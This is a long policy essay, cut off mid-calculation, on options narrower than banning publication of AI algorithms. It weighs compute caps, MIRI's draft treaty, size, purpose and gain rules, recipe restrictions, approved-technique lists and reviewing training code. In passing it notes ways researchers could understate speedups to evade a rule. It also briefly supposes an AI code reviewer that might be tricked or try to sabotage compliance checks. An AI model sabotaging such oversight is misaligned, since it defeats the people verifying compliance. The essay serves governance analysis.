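# Narrower alternatives to banning the publication of AI algorithms

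## What a publication ban would cover, and what the narrower options are

A publication ban on AI algorithms is a rule that forbids researchers from publishing any result in a whole category of AI methods, regardless of how risky the individual result is. Its advocates mostly want governments to halt the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until someone knows how to build it safely. But AI shares its mathematics and software with statistics, optimization, neuroscience, medicine and other sciences that do not aim at general-purpose AI, so a ban on a whole category would also block papers in those fields. Computer chips look much easier to control than algorithms, so judging the narrower options first requires understanding why anyone would restrict algorithms at all.

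### Why a limit on computation wears out

AI progress has three inputs: computing power, algorithms and data. Ben Buchanan summarizes how they fit together in CSET's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (2020), writing that "machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data". During training, a computer adjusts a model's parameters, which are billions of numbers inside it, until the model does well on its training data. Computing power limits how much adjusting the developer can do, and is usually measured in FLOPs, or arithmetic operations. The algorithms are the training procedure, which includes the model's architecture (its layout), the optimizer (the rule for each adjustment), and much else.

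Plans for restraining AI usually begin with a cap on the FLOP in a training run, because governments can monitor computing power. A large run takes thousands of specialized chips, which are expensive and come from a handful of factories. Algorithms are harder to monitor because they can be shared in a PDF.

The cap becomes less effective over time because algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed for a given capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures this progress both as that reduction and as a rise in capability for a fixed amount of computation, but the reduction matters more for a cap. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives 3× to 60× a year as the range of estimates for how fast the requirement falls. Suppose lawmakers set the limit a hundredfold below the amount of computation that would produce a dangerous model. That margin would last a little over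 four years if the requirement fell threefold a year, two years at tenfold, and less than fourteen months at sixtyfold. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which has also written the most detailed proposals for restricting AI research.

Barnett argues that as the margin shrinks, regulators must keep lowering the cap, and dangerous training becomes possible on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough, controlling AI by limiting computation would probably become infeasible. He considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, and concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than "a few months" would likely need some restrictions on research.

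Average rates of progress may also hide the worst cases. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. That equals around two years of ordinary progress, and another such jump could come with little warning. An approach other than deep learning might need so few chips that the cap would never constrain it. Scher and colleagues also point out that humans learn from far less data than current models do, which suggests that much more efficient procedures remain to be found.

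A cap on large training runs also does not stop people from discovering methods. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) reports an earlier analysis in which Barnett found that researchers had developed around half of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no reliable way to find all clusters that small.

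This is a strong argument, because a cap on computation alone would eventually stop working, nobody knows when, and nobody can take back a method once it is public. *Why a research ban?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, concludes that better algorithms are as deadly as better hardware. It estimates that a law against publishing such algorithms would stop about 99.9 percent of individuals and almost every company, and that police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest. The percentage is a guess with no data behind it, but the assumption that most scientists and firms obey the law is reasonable.

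The least certain part of the case is how fast software improves and why. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho puts software progress at around 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×. The error bars on the estimates he collected run from about 1.1× to 300×. He also suspects that most of the gain comes from better data, which a ban on publishing algorithms might not cover at all. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the switch from an older architecture, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both give larger gains at larger scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26× at 3×10¹⁶ FLOP.

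If that pattern holds, someone with a small cluster gains much less from new methods than they would at the headline rates, and caps last longer than Barnett fears. But this is one study, and it extrapolates across five orders of magnitude, from small experiments to 10²³ FLOP. Ho adds that capabilities rose over the preceding year without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. There is still a case for restricting something, but it may apply more to data and a few large innovations than to the steady flow of algorithm papers, and that favors a narrower rule.

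### The two drafts of Article VIII

MIRI's proposal has two versions, both with the research restrictions in Article VIII. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, accompanied the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in September 2025. The agreement by Scher and colleagues followed that November. Both versions would also cap training runs and require monitoring of large chip clusters. No government backs either version.

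The September draft restricts any improvement to the "methods used to create frontier models" that would raise capabilities or efficiency. These methods include architectures, optimizers, tokenizers (which cut text into units), data curation and generation, ways of splitting work among chips, and training algorithms. They don't include prompting, because it doesn't change the model's parameters. The draft also restricts all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning, training methods for decentralized or consumer hardware, and work on better AI chips.

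This version sets no minimum size for an improvement, so a one percent gain counts, as the transformer would have. A statistician who finds a faster optimizer has done Restricted Research if it would also speed up the training of a frontier model, even if she has never thought about language models.

The November agreement restricts only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification. An improvement in training methods counts if it would "significantly" increase the capabilities of general-purpose systems toward superintelligence, or "dramatically" reduce the computation needed to develop them. Decentralized training counts if it would allow ASI development outside monitored facilities or evade the caps. Other paradigms are no longer restricted as a whole, but the commentary allows for restricting brain-inspired AI, connectomics (the mapping of neural wiring)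 and old-style symbolic AI if any of them seems likely to lead to ASI. The restrictions on chip research remain. Application-specific work that does not advance general cognitive capabilities is "permitted and encouraged". Examples include medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science and climate modeling.

This is a large improvement for other sciences, though perhaps smaller than it looks. A drug-discovery paper has an exempt purpose, but if it contains a generally useful training trick, it may still have the effect the ban is meant to prevent. A theorem in optimization has no specific application, so the exemption doesn't help it, and whether it is banned depends on what "dramatically" means. The commentary is also broader than the article it explains. In it, Scher and colleagues want the ban to cover any work that could improve AI capabilities or training efficiency, which is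 close to the September wording.

In both versions, an international office, the Research Controls division, sets the boundary in practice by interpreting the categories, answering researchers' questions about them and proposing changes. Under the September draft, the treaty body's director-general could also change the boundary immediately, for up to thirty days, if waiting would pose a security risk.

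The division also sorts all Restricted Research into two classes. Controlled Research may continue, but governments must monitor it and open it to the division's review. Banned Research must stop, and governments must prevent anyone in their jurisdiction from doing it. (Scher's 2026 paper uses "restricted research" for the banned class only.) Neither draft specifies which kinds of work belong in which class.

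The prohibition on publishing applies to Banned Research. States must not assist, encourage or share such research, for example by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. A university course on a Banned method would therefore be as much of a breach as a paper. The list is long because people can split a project across borders. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second country remotely operates chips in a third. Article VIII does not forbid publishing Controlled Research, although Scher includes review before publication among the possible checks on it. How far the article amounts to a publication ban thus depends on how the division classifies research. It would be a full ban if the division classed every new optimizer as Banned, but more like supervision if it classed most of them as Controlled.

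### Banning research, banning publication, banning use

People often treat these three as the same thing. The If Anyone Builds It page on the subject has "research ban" in its title but argues from the deterrent effect of making publication illegal. To see the difference, suppose a university group finds an optimizer that halves the cost of training general-purpose models and also fits epidemiological models faster.

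- Under a ban on research, the experiments themselves are unlawful, whether or not anyone ever reads about them.
- Under a ban on publication, the group may run the experiments and build on the result, but may not release it. The epidemiologists never hear of it.
- Under a ban on use, the paper comes out and the epidemiologists benefit, but no company may train a large general-purpose model with the method.

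Only the research ban covers methods that a company finds and keeps to itself. It is also the most intrusive to enforce, since inspectors must use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to look for work that leaves no public trace.

A publication ban restricts the spread of a method from its discoverers to others who could use it. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, proposes limits on publishing algorithms that make training or running models much more efficient, to apply when dangerous training becomes cheap. Such limits would not stop the discoverers' own progress, and a company that already keeps its best methods secret would lose little beyond the chance to read about other people's. If AI systems do most of the research inside a few companies, those companies will have less need for anyone's papers, and Barnett expects restrictions aimed at human researchers to become far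 less effective.

Enforcing a ban on use depends on seeing the training runs, which requires monitoring chips. The November agreement partly includes such a ban, since inspectors would check that permitted medium-sized runs use only approved methods. A ban on use is hardest to enforce on unmonitored machines, where algorithmic progress also does the most to undermine a cap.

Scher and colleagues suggest that domestic restrictions could start with the publication and funding of research, reasoning that most researchers want to obey the law and stay employed. A government could therefore ban publication years before it bans research, or without ever banning research.

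The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, published a plan in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. According to *Total research transparency would be nice*, the plan mainly relies on participants letting one another see all AI research and deciding on that basis what to regulate. It would slow AI development through transparency rather than secrecy, the opposite of Article VIII's approach to publication, though both stem from much the same fear.

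### The narrower options and their two tests

There are five main options between a full publication ban and no restriction. A rule could cover only frontier-scale training recipes, meaning the full working instructions (architecture, data mixture, settings, order of training stages, fixes for failures) for models that take about as much computation to train as the largest current ones. A rule could instead leave publication unrestricted and control which methods developers use in large training runs. Pre-publication review would have someone other than its authors check a paper before release, who could approve, change, delay or stop it. An embargo would hold a result back until a fixed date. Tiered access would give readers different amounts of a result according to their need and vetting. For example, everyone might get the theorem, but only approved laboratories would get the code.

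Two tests apply to all of these options. One is whether the option slows the spread of capability-relevant methods, meaning those that would noticeably raise the ability of general-purpose AI systems or cut the cost of building them. The right comparison is with what would have happened without the option. If a rival group is three months from finding the same method independently, withholding the paper delays the method's spread by three months at most.

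The other test is whether the option spares the other sciences. A restriction harms them most obviously by blocking or delaying papers they would otherwise get. It also does less visible harm when researchers do not write a paper because they cannot tell whether publishing it would be lawful.

Supporters of a halt accept this second test. Scher and colleagues hope for "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", but concede that the restriction may have to be somewhat broad within AI. Scher also warns that even well-meaning officials could implement restrictions badly and damage unrestricted research. The two tests conflict because a training method is valuable to AI developers largely for working on many kinds of problem, which is also why a neuroscientist or a statistician may want it. A full ban would probably slow diffusion the most and harm other sciences the most, so the question for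 each narrower option is how much it would still slow diffusion while allowing harmless papers.

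## Deciding which results to restrict

Every restriction narrower than a full ban needs a rule for which papers it covers. The people who have worked out how restrictions might operate have mostly left this rule to others. Scher puts it outside the scope of his work on verification. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how companies could protect their methods from theft, leaves each company to decide which methods deserve protection.

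A rule could restrict results based on the purpose of the research, the size of the experiments, the efficiency gain the authors measure, or a list of named techniques. It should cover dangerous methods, spare harmless ones, and let authors predict whether their work will be restricted, ideally before they start.

### Going by purpose or by name

Article VIII of MIRI's November agreement restricts research largely by purpose, covering work toward superintelligence and exempting specific applications. Some companies have voluntarily drawn a similar line. According to Semafor's February 2024 news report *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, Anthropic said it would keep publishing all of its safety research, but it held back capabilities findings for competitive reasons.

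A rule based on purpose spares other sciences, and authors know their own purpose before they begin. But the risk comes from the method, whatever the author's purpose, and a drug-discovery paper can contain a generally useful training trick. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, considered screening projects for risk at the outset and noted a similar difficulty, that much AI research develops very general capabilities that people can later use for many things. The same problem arises in safety research. The discussion of *On closed door AI safety research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people struggle to check), which also helps developers build more capable models.

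A paper's purpose is also easy to restate. If a paper on cheaper training is lawful when its examples are climate models and unlawful when they are chatbots, many researchers will use climate models as their examples. So the rule misses general methods with an innocent purpose, and it restricts failed ideas just because their authors had ambitious goals.

A list of named techniques avoids arguments about motive, because authors can check whether their technique is on it. The list has to be specific, since one made of Scher and colleagues' broad categories, such as optimizers, would be close to a full ban. But a specific list can't include techniques that haven't been invented yet, as the transformer hadn't been in 2016. Publishing the list would also reveal which techniques the government considers most powerful.

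Lists work best for techniques that are dangerous because of what they make possible, regardless of how efficient they are. The clearest example is decentralized training, which both drafts of Article VIII restrict. It lets people train one model across many small sites, which would help them avoid inspection even if it saved no computation.

### Going by the size of the experiment

Experiment size is the easiest criterion for authors to apply. Before training a language model, they can estimate the computation required as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 3 billion parameters trained on 60 billion tokens would need about 10²¹ FLOP. The criterion doesn't require anyone to judge motives, and it exempts theorems with no experiments.

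The rule makes sense only if small experiments rarely produce important methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much computation past methods needed. Barnett studied two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and three earlier models that they built on. He used the developers' descriptions to catalogue 36 innovations in pretraining, the first and usually the most expensive stage of training. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the capacity of the hardware. He then counted how many innovations would have fit under various caps.

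About half would have fit under the cap of eight H100s that Scher cites, and about half under a cap equal to the computation used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which he estimates at around 10²¹ FLOP. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4×10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100. AdamW, for years the standard optimizer for language models, took less than half that much computation.

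A size threshold at either level would have exempted half of the catalogued innovations, including the most famous one. The rule would also have to count both operations and hardware. A threshold on hardware alone would be looser still, because a few chips can do a lot of computation if they run long enough. At 40 percent of their peak speed, eight H100s pass 10²¹ FLOP in about four days and reach 10²³ in a year. A threshold on operations alone would miss work that needs many chips but little computation. Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no computation, often because they were faster ways of doing an identical calculation and needed no full training run to confirm. One of them, ZeRO, which spreads a model's training state across many chips, still required hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

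Barnett's estimates may be too high in some ways and too low in others. He counted only the experiments in the published papers, so the researchers used more computation than he estimated, but researchers short of chips could probably have managed with less. He left out closed models, later training stages, and follow-up work that confirmed the methods at larger scale. He also counted each innovation as one, regardless of how much it contributed, so half of the innovations could account for much more or much less than half of the progress. Excluding innovations that used almost no computation, the operations per innovation rose about 2.5× a year. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will use hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. A fixed threshold would then cover more of the field each year without anyone deciding to expand it.

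The best argument for a size rule is that the most important methods bring larger gains at larger scale, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found. Hans Gundlach and his colleagues at MIT defined a method's gain as f(C), where the new method needs computation C/f(C) to match the performance the old one reaches with C.

The growth of f depends on how fast each method improves with computation. Suppose a model's avoidable prediction error falls in proportion to C^(−a) under the old method and C^(−b) under the new one. Setting the two errors equal shows that f(C) is proportional to C^(1 − a/b). The new method therefore saves everyone the same fraction if a and b are equal, but the saving grows with C if b is larger.

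Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers and LSTMs, with at most 29 million parameters, and removed or replaced components to see what each contributed. Most changes gave a gain of less than 2×. Together, the tested changes gave a 7.9× gain over the LSTM, less than the 21.7× predicted by multiplying their individual gains. Including published estimates for better data, tokenizers and other changes they did not test brings the small-scale total to about 76×.

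The picture changes at scale. They extrapolated to 1.3×10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and arrived at a total gain of about 3,360×:

| Source of the gain | Estimated gain at 1.3×10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| Switch from the LSTM to an early transformer | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7× |
| Everything else in their reconstruction | 2.6× |

The first two depend on scale and make up 88 percent of the gain, measured logarithmically. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20×.

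*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a different total from the same research: 6,930×, of which 2,700× depends on scale. The total has since halved, but the share that depends on scale has barely changed, so the share is the more trustworthy result. That share contradicts *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which fitted statistical models to past results and found that changes in the exponents had contributed a negligible amount. A controlled experiment, even with the long extrapolation, is better evidence on this than a fit to whatever models people happened to build.

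If most of the gain appears only at scale, a paper with only small experiments offers small groups a modest improvement and large developers an idea that someone must still pay to test on a big model. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. Scher adds that validation takes enough chips to make a secret project easier to detect. Small experiments can also be misleading. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised developers to put most extra computation into bigger models, a mistake that later work traced partly to the small size of their experiments. Much larger experiments corrected it in 2022. Publishing large experiments therefore gives others results that are expensive to obtain, which is a good reason to restrict papers by the size of their experiments.

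The transformer fits both findings, since it has the largest scale-dependent gain on record and came from a very small experiment. Experiment size indicates how much a paper proves, but it is a poor guide to how valuable the method will eventually be. A rule based on experiment size would therefore probably slow efforts to confirm methods much more than efforts to invent them.

It might also push invention in a bad direction. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favored methods that work best at large scale, but suggests that researchers may have found those methods because computing power was growing, and might have found different ones if it had grown less. Barnett similarly expects that scarce computing power would push researchers toward methods that need less of it. If so, combining a cap on training runs with free publication of small experiments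 would reward the research that makes the cap useless.

### Going by the measured gain

A gain rule would restrict any method that cuts the computation needed to reach a given performance by more than some factor, say 1.5×. This is the most direct approach, because the gain is what makes a method relevant to capabilities, but the gain is very hard to measure.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten rival optimizers on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The inventors of recent optimizers had mostly claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast, and at 1.2 billion parameters the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times. Many of the original comparisons had used a badly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied setup, changing only the learning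 rate (the size of each adjustment) made AdamW twice as fast.

A threshold of 1.5× would have restricted most of these optimizers based on their inventors' figures, but none based on Wen and colleagues'. Even careful groups disagree with each other: another benchmark from the same period ranked the optimizers differently, apparently because its training runs processed less text per adjustment.

Authors now benefit from exaggerating their speedups. If a rule restricted results with large speedups, they would benefit from understating them instead. They could easily do this without reporting anything false, by choosing a strong baseline or a model size at which the speedup is small. A reviewer would have to repeat the experiments to notice.

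Choosing an official baseline would help, but whoever chose it would largely decide which papers count as dangerous. Gundlach and colleagues describe how measured efficiency gains depend on the baseline. One example is a series of ever-larger models with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Their efficiency seems to grow by about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but it is a constant 2× when measured against an ordinary transformer.

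Authors also learn the size of the gain only at the end of the project. They may not learn it even then if the method depends on scale, since it could make small models worse and large ones better. Other methods improve training or models without reducing the FLOP count. FlashAttention saves time and energy but leaves the number of operations unchanged, and instruction tuning makes models more useful without reducing the compute needed for pretraining. A rule based on the size of the gain would therefore be least reliable for the methods that matter most.

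### Restricting only the recipe

A narrower proposal leaves ideas alone and restricts only frontier-scale training recipes. A typical methods paper contains a central idea, some mathematics and a comparison on models small enough to train many times. Someone who wanted to build a large model from such papers would still be missing most of the following:

- The data mixture, meaning which sources to use and in what proportions, how to filter them, and how much text to generate with other models.
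- Settings that work at scale. A learning rate that suits a small model can ruin a large one, and long runs on many chips fail in ways that short runs don't.
- The order of the stages, including when to change the data and when to move from pretraining to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).
- Failed attempts. Papers rarely report these, but at frontier scale each dead end that a reader can avoid may save an expensive run.
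- Training environments, which are collections of tasks with automatic scoring in which a model practices during reinforcement learning.

A record of failures can be systematic. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) used AI agents to search for better training recipes, and its public archive has a row for every trial they submitted, with the hypothesis, the earlier trial it built on and the change in score. A log like this from a frontier developer would help a competitor far more than a paper about the one change that worked.

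Two studies from 2026 suggest that these details matter a lot. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined publicly known model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, trained the combinations from scratch, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had cut the required computation by 12.0× and better model designs by 3.7×. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which have room for a lot of mediocre text. They also think better designs helped mainly by preventing instability and memory problems that would have made larger amounts of computation unusable. Knowing how to prevent those problems is also recipe knowledge, and efficiency figures from small models barely reflect its value.

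In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared the scores of 809 models, released between late 2022 and early 2025, on a broad knowledge test. They separated the effect of training computation from progress shared by the whole field and from advantages specific to one developer. At the frontier, computation accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance. Among smaller models, some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their computation as others. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

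This evidence gives mixed support for a recipe rule. Know-how differs enormously between developers, so there is something worth withholding, but on these figures it helps people build good small models more than overtake the leaders. The 61× figure also probably overstates what a recipe could pass on, because it includes gains from learning from larger models' outputs and from tuning for the kind of question on the test.

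The rule would do little harm to other sciences, since neuroscientists and statisticians do not publish instructions for frontier-scale language models. Developers could also predict whether it applies to them, because they know whether they have trained such a model. And it may be easier to enforce than a rule against sharing ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a few lines of code or a short conversation can pass on some insights. People are less likely to give away a complete recipe by accident, because it is long.

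The rule has three weaknesses. First, it would mainly affect developers who publish. Semafor reported that Google and OpenAI were already sharing little about their best models by early 2024, so the burden would fall on companies like Meta and DeepSeek. Outside researchers would also lose a lot of information. Barnett could compile his catalogue only because Meta and DeepSeek had described their models in detail.

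Second, unless the rule covered each component of the recipe, developers could get around it by publishing the recipe in pieces, with the data mixture in one paper and the settings in another. A company that releases a model's parameters also reveals some of the methods behind them, especially the architecture, which users need to run the model.

Third, much useful recipe knowledge comes from work below the frontier. Patel and Han measured their 12× figure with public datasets and small training runs, which a frontier-only rule would not restrict.

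### Who benefits from publication

Which of these rules is best depends partly on who would use the restricted knowledge. After OpenAI initially withheld the full version of GPT-2 over fears of fake text, critics borrowed an argument from computer security, where publishing a flaw helps defenders fix it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) offer a framework for deciding when that argument works.

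Publication helps attackers less if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from one another anyway, or if they cannot understand or apply it. The attackers who gain most are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", able to use the result but not to find it themselves. Who falls in this zone depends on what the paper contains. A deep insight helps strong groups that came close to finding it, code helps weaker groups, and trained parameters help people who cannot afford the training.

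The same two questions apply to defenders, who also need to know how many people will work on a defense after reading the paper, whether an effective defense exists, and how expensive it is to put in place everywhere. Software flaws are relatively easy to defend against because programmers can often write a fix within weeks and distribute it automatically. Many misuses of AI are harder to defend against. When criminals cloned a chief executive's voice to deceive someone over the phone, they exploited the fact that people recognize each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research reduces security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does.

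The framework addresses deliberate misuse and explicitly leaves out broader risks from the spread of technology. It is unclear how much of it still applies when the concern is that more groups can build very capable AI.

The half about attackers applies well here if "developers" replaces "attackers". Independent rediscovery limits what withholding can achieve, and the ability to apply a method now includes having enough chips. The paper also tells researchers to ignore the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is the right approach for a law, which binds everyone in the field at once, but only within its jurisdiction. A decision to restrict a result therefore still has to account for rediscovery abroad or inside a company that never publishes.

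Publishing a cheaper way to train models usually does little to help defenders, because they can't patch against it. The closest comparison in the paper is uranium enrichment, where knowing how to design a centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Publication does have some defensive value, because regulators can learn from it that they need to lower a cap, and safety researchers may get a more realistic system to study. But neither group needs the details to be public. Because publication helps defenders so little, the framework would favor withholding almost every capability-relevant method. This conclusion is too strong to act on by itself, because Shevlane and Dafoe also leave out the ordinary scientific benefits of publication, which are most of the benefits for a general-purpose method.

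A recipe for frontier-scale training mainly helps organizations that have thousands of chips but lack experience, such as a rich company entering the field or a government starting a national project. Methods that need little hardware help almost anyone, including people whom inspectors aren't monitoring. If the goal is to slow competition between large developers, restricting recipes makes sense. If governments already cap and monitor large training runs, those limits constrain the inexperienced organizations too, and the bigger threat is a method that works on small or scattered machines, which a restriction on recipes wouldn't cover.

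### Six imagined papers

To see where the rules disagree, suppose six groups want to publish:

- An optimizer for language models, tested on models of up to 500 million parameters, with a claimed speedup of 2×.
- A full training report for a new frontier-scale model.
- A method for training one model over ordinary internet connections, tested with a few chips in each of two cities.
- A statistician's proof that a relative of AdamW converges when the data are noisy.
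- A model of the visual cortex, fitted to recordings from mice on 32 H100s over two weeks.
- An interpretability tool that shows which internal features of a small language model produce a given answer.

The purpose rule covers work meant to improve general-purpose AI. The size rule covers experiments that use more than 10²¹ FLOP or eight H100-equivalents. The gain rule covers methods that cut the computation needed by a factor of at least 1.5. The list contains the broad categories that Scher and colleagues use, including optimizers and ways of splitting work among chips. The last column covers only full recipes for models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold above which their agreement would prohibit training.

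| Paper | Purpose | Size | Gain | List | Recipes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | Restricted | Free | Depends on the baseline | Restricted | Free |
| Training report | Restricted | Restricted | Unclear | Restricted | Restricted |
| Decentralized training | Depends on the stated aim | Free | Free | Restricted | Free |
| Convergence proof | Free | Free | Free | Restricted | Free |
| Visual cortex model | Free | Restricted | Free | Free | Free |
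| Interpretability tool | Free | Free | Free | Free | Free |

The four general rules lead to the same decision only for the interpretability tool. Even that decision could be wrong, because a developer might use the tool to find weaknesses in a model and fix the training data.

Each rule also makes at least one serious mistake. The size rule restricts the neuroscientists because they need a lot of computation, and it exempts decentralized training. The list restricts the statistician for studying a technique that language models also use. It is unclear whether the gain rule restricts the training report, because the report describes a finished model and doesn't compare a new method with an old one. That report may be the most valuable of the six documents. The purpose rule does fairly well, but the decentralized training group could escape it by saying they want to help universities share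 machines.

For these six papers, the best simple policy is to restrict full recipes and a very short list of methods that includes decentralized training. That would block the training report and the decentralized method and release the other four. Releasing the optimizer is a judgment call. The Chinese model Kimi K2 uses a variant of Muon, one of the optimizers that Wen and colleagues tested, so at least one major developer thought a modest gain was worth having. But restricting every modest gain would mean restricting most of the field's research.

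This policy, like most of the others, would have allowed publication of the transformer. "Attention Is All You Need" presented it in 2017 as a method for machine translation, which could easily count as a specific application under a purpose rule. The experiments were small. The paper did report less training compute than earlier systems needed, so a gain rule might have restricted it, though the results didn't show how useful it would be at a thousand times the scale. The only sure way to stop its publication was to restrict all new architectures, which would also have stopped hundreds of useless ones. The next idea of this kind will probably be published under a narrow rule, so anyone who adopts one also needs a way to deal with such ideas after publication.

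## Controlling the use of a method and leaving its publication free

A restriction on use takes effect after publication, when a regulator decides whether developers may use a method in large training runs. The regulator can wait until a method's importance becomes clear and still keep it out of those runs. Nobody has to recognize that importance from the original paper, which for the transformer was a paper on machine translation.

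MIRI's November 2025 agreement contains a detailed mechanism for controlling the use of a method. It also forbids publishing Banned Research, so this option would keep MIRI's controls on use but drop its publication ban.

### The approved list

Scher and colleagues divide training runs by the total computation they use:

| Size of the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
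| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, written approval, approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

Any process that adjusts a model's parameters counts as training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For models that predate the agreement, further training may not exceed 10²³ FLOP.

The upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is low. A run of that size costs around a million dollars, and DeepSeek-V3 took three times as much computation. The list therefore governs medium-sized models, while frontier-scale training stops altogether. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four set ceilings, which range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and two of the proposals require licenses only for runs of at least 10²⁵ FLOP. A government that wanted an approved list without halting frontier training could apply the list to runs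 of that size.

Before a run in the middle band starts, the developer's government must send the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert agency, a report with all the training code and data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility then check that the code uses only techniques on the AI Technique Whitelist. Both countries' inspectors must approve the run in writing, and either side can demand changes. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause.

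The agreement gives much less detail on how a technique gets onto the list. Article IV has the technical body maintain the list, and Article III lets either the United States or China veto a change. Neither article sets a deadline, so approval could be delayed indefinitely. Nor does either article specify what evidence a technique needs or give researchers a way to apply. Article VIII lets researchers request changes to the boundaries of restricted research, but there is no equivalent process for the list.

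This is probably because MIRI expected few additions to the list. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, monitored runs could use algorithms that existed before the agreement, and monitors would flag anything newer as a violation of the research restrictions. If research and publication are unrestricted, a new technique is no longer evidence of a violation, and the list needs a proper procedure for adding techniques.

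The September draft on If Anyone Builds It had no list, but it let a developer go ahead if the agency did not respond to a report within thirty days. The agency could extend this period as often as it liked, though governments could appeal against excessive delays.

### Reading the training code

Someone who develops a method on a small hidden cluster will probably want a much larger one to train the final model, and the agreement has the largest clusters monitored. Scher therefore proposes that inspectors review the code of all training runs on monitored clusters, or of those above some size, to check that every algorithm is either previously known or irrelevant to frontier AI. If publication is free, an unapproved method could pass as "previously known" once it was published, so inspectors would have to check the code against the approved list instead.

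Much of this review could be automated. For code at AI companies, Scher suggests an AI reviewer that reports only findings about compliance, for example that a program implements a novel training algorithm. If a similar reviewer checked training runs, inspectors would learn which run had broken the rule and roughly why, but they would see the code, data mixture and settings only if a finding led to human review. They would not learn whether anyone was using the same method on unmonitored chips. Even a bare finding would reveal to a rival government that a company has an algorithm worth stealing.

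Article IV as written offers much less privacy. Inspectors may not remove data or storage devices, but they can read the code, and the technical body shares information about declared runs with the United States and China. (The September draft would have kept this information confidential unless the run violated the treaty.) It would be odd for a rule meant to slow diffusion to let the two leading AI powers read each other's training code. If automated review worked, it would avoid much of this problem.

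Scher names two obstacles. Outside inspectors need to know that the right review happens every time, and the AI reviewer has to be competent, hard to trick and not trying to sabotage the process. Inspectors also need evidence that the chips ran the reviewed code. Article VII would help because it lets the technical body arrange to rerun declared workloads and compare the results.

Data is harder to review than code. Scher suggests limiting how much AI-generated text developers use, which models produce it, or which subjects it covers, but methods for proving what data went into a model are not ready for use. This gap is serious if, as Patel and Han found, better data has saved more computation than better model designs.

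The list also misses methods that work after training. Barnett points out that developers can make some models more capable by running them for longer, without changing their parameters. A rule about training runs would not require approval to use a published technique for doing this.

### What sixteen chips can do

The agreement requires any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility. Smaller clusters can stay where they are. At 40 percent of peak speed, 16 H100s perform

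16 × 990×10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 6.3×10¹⁵ FLOP per second,

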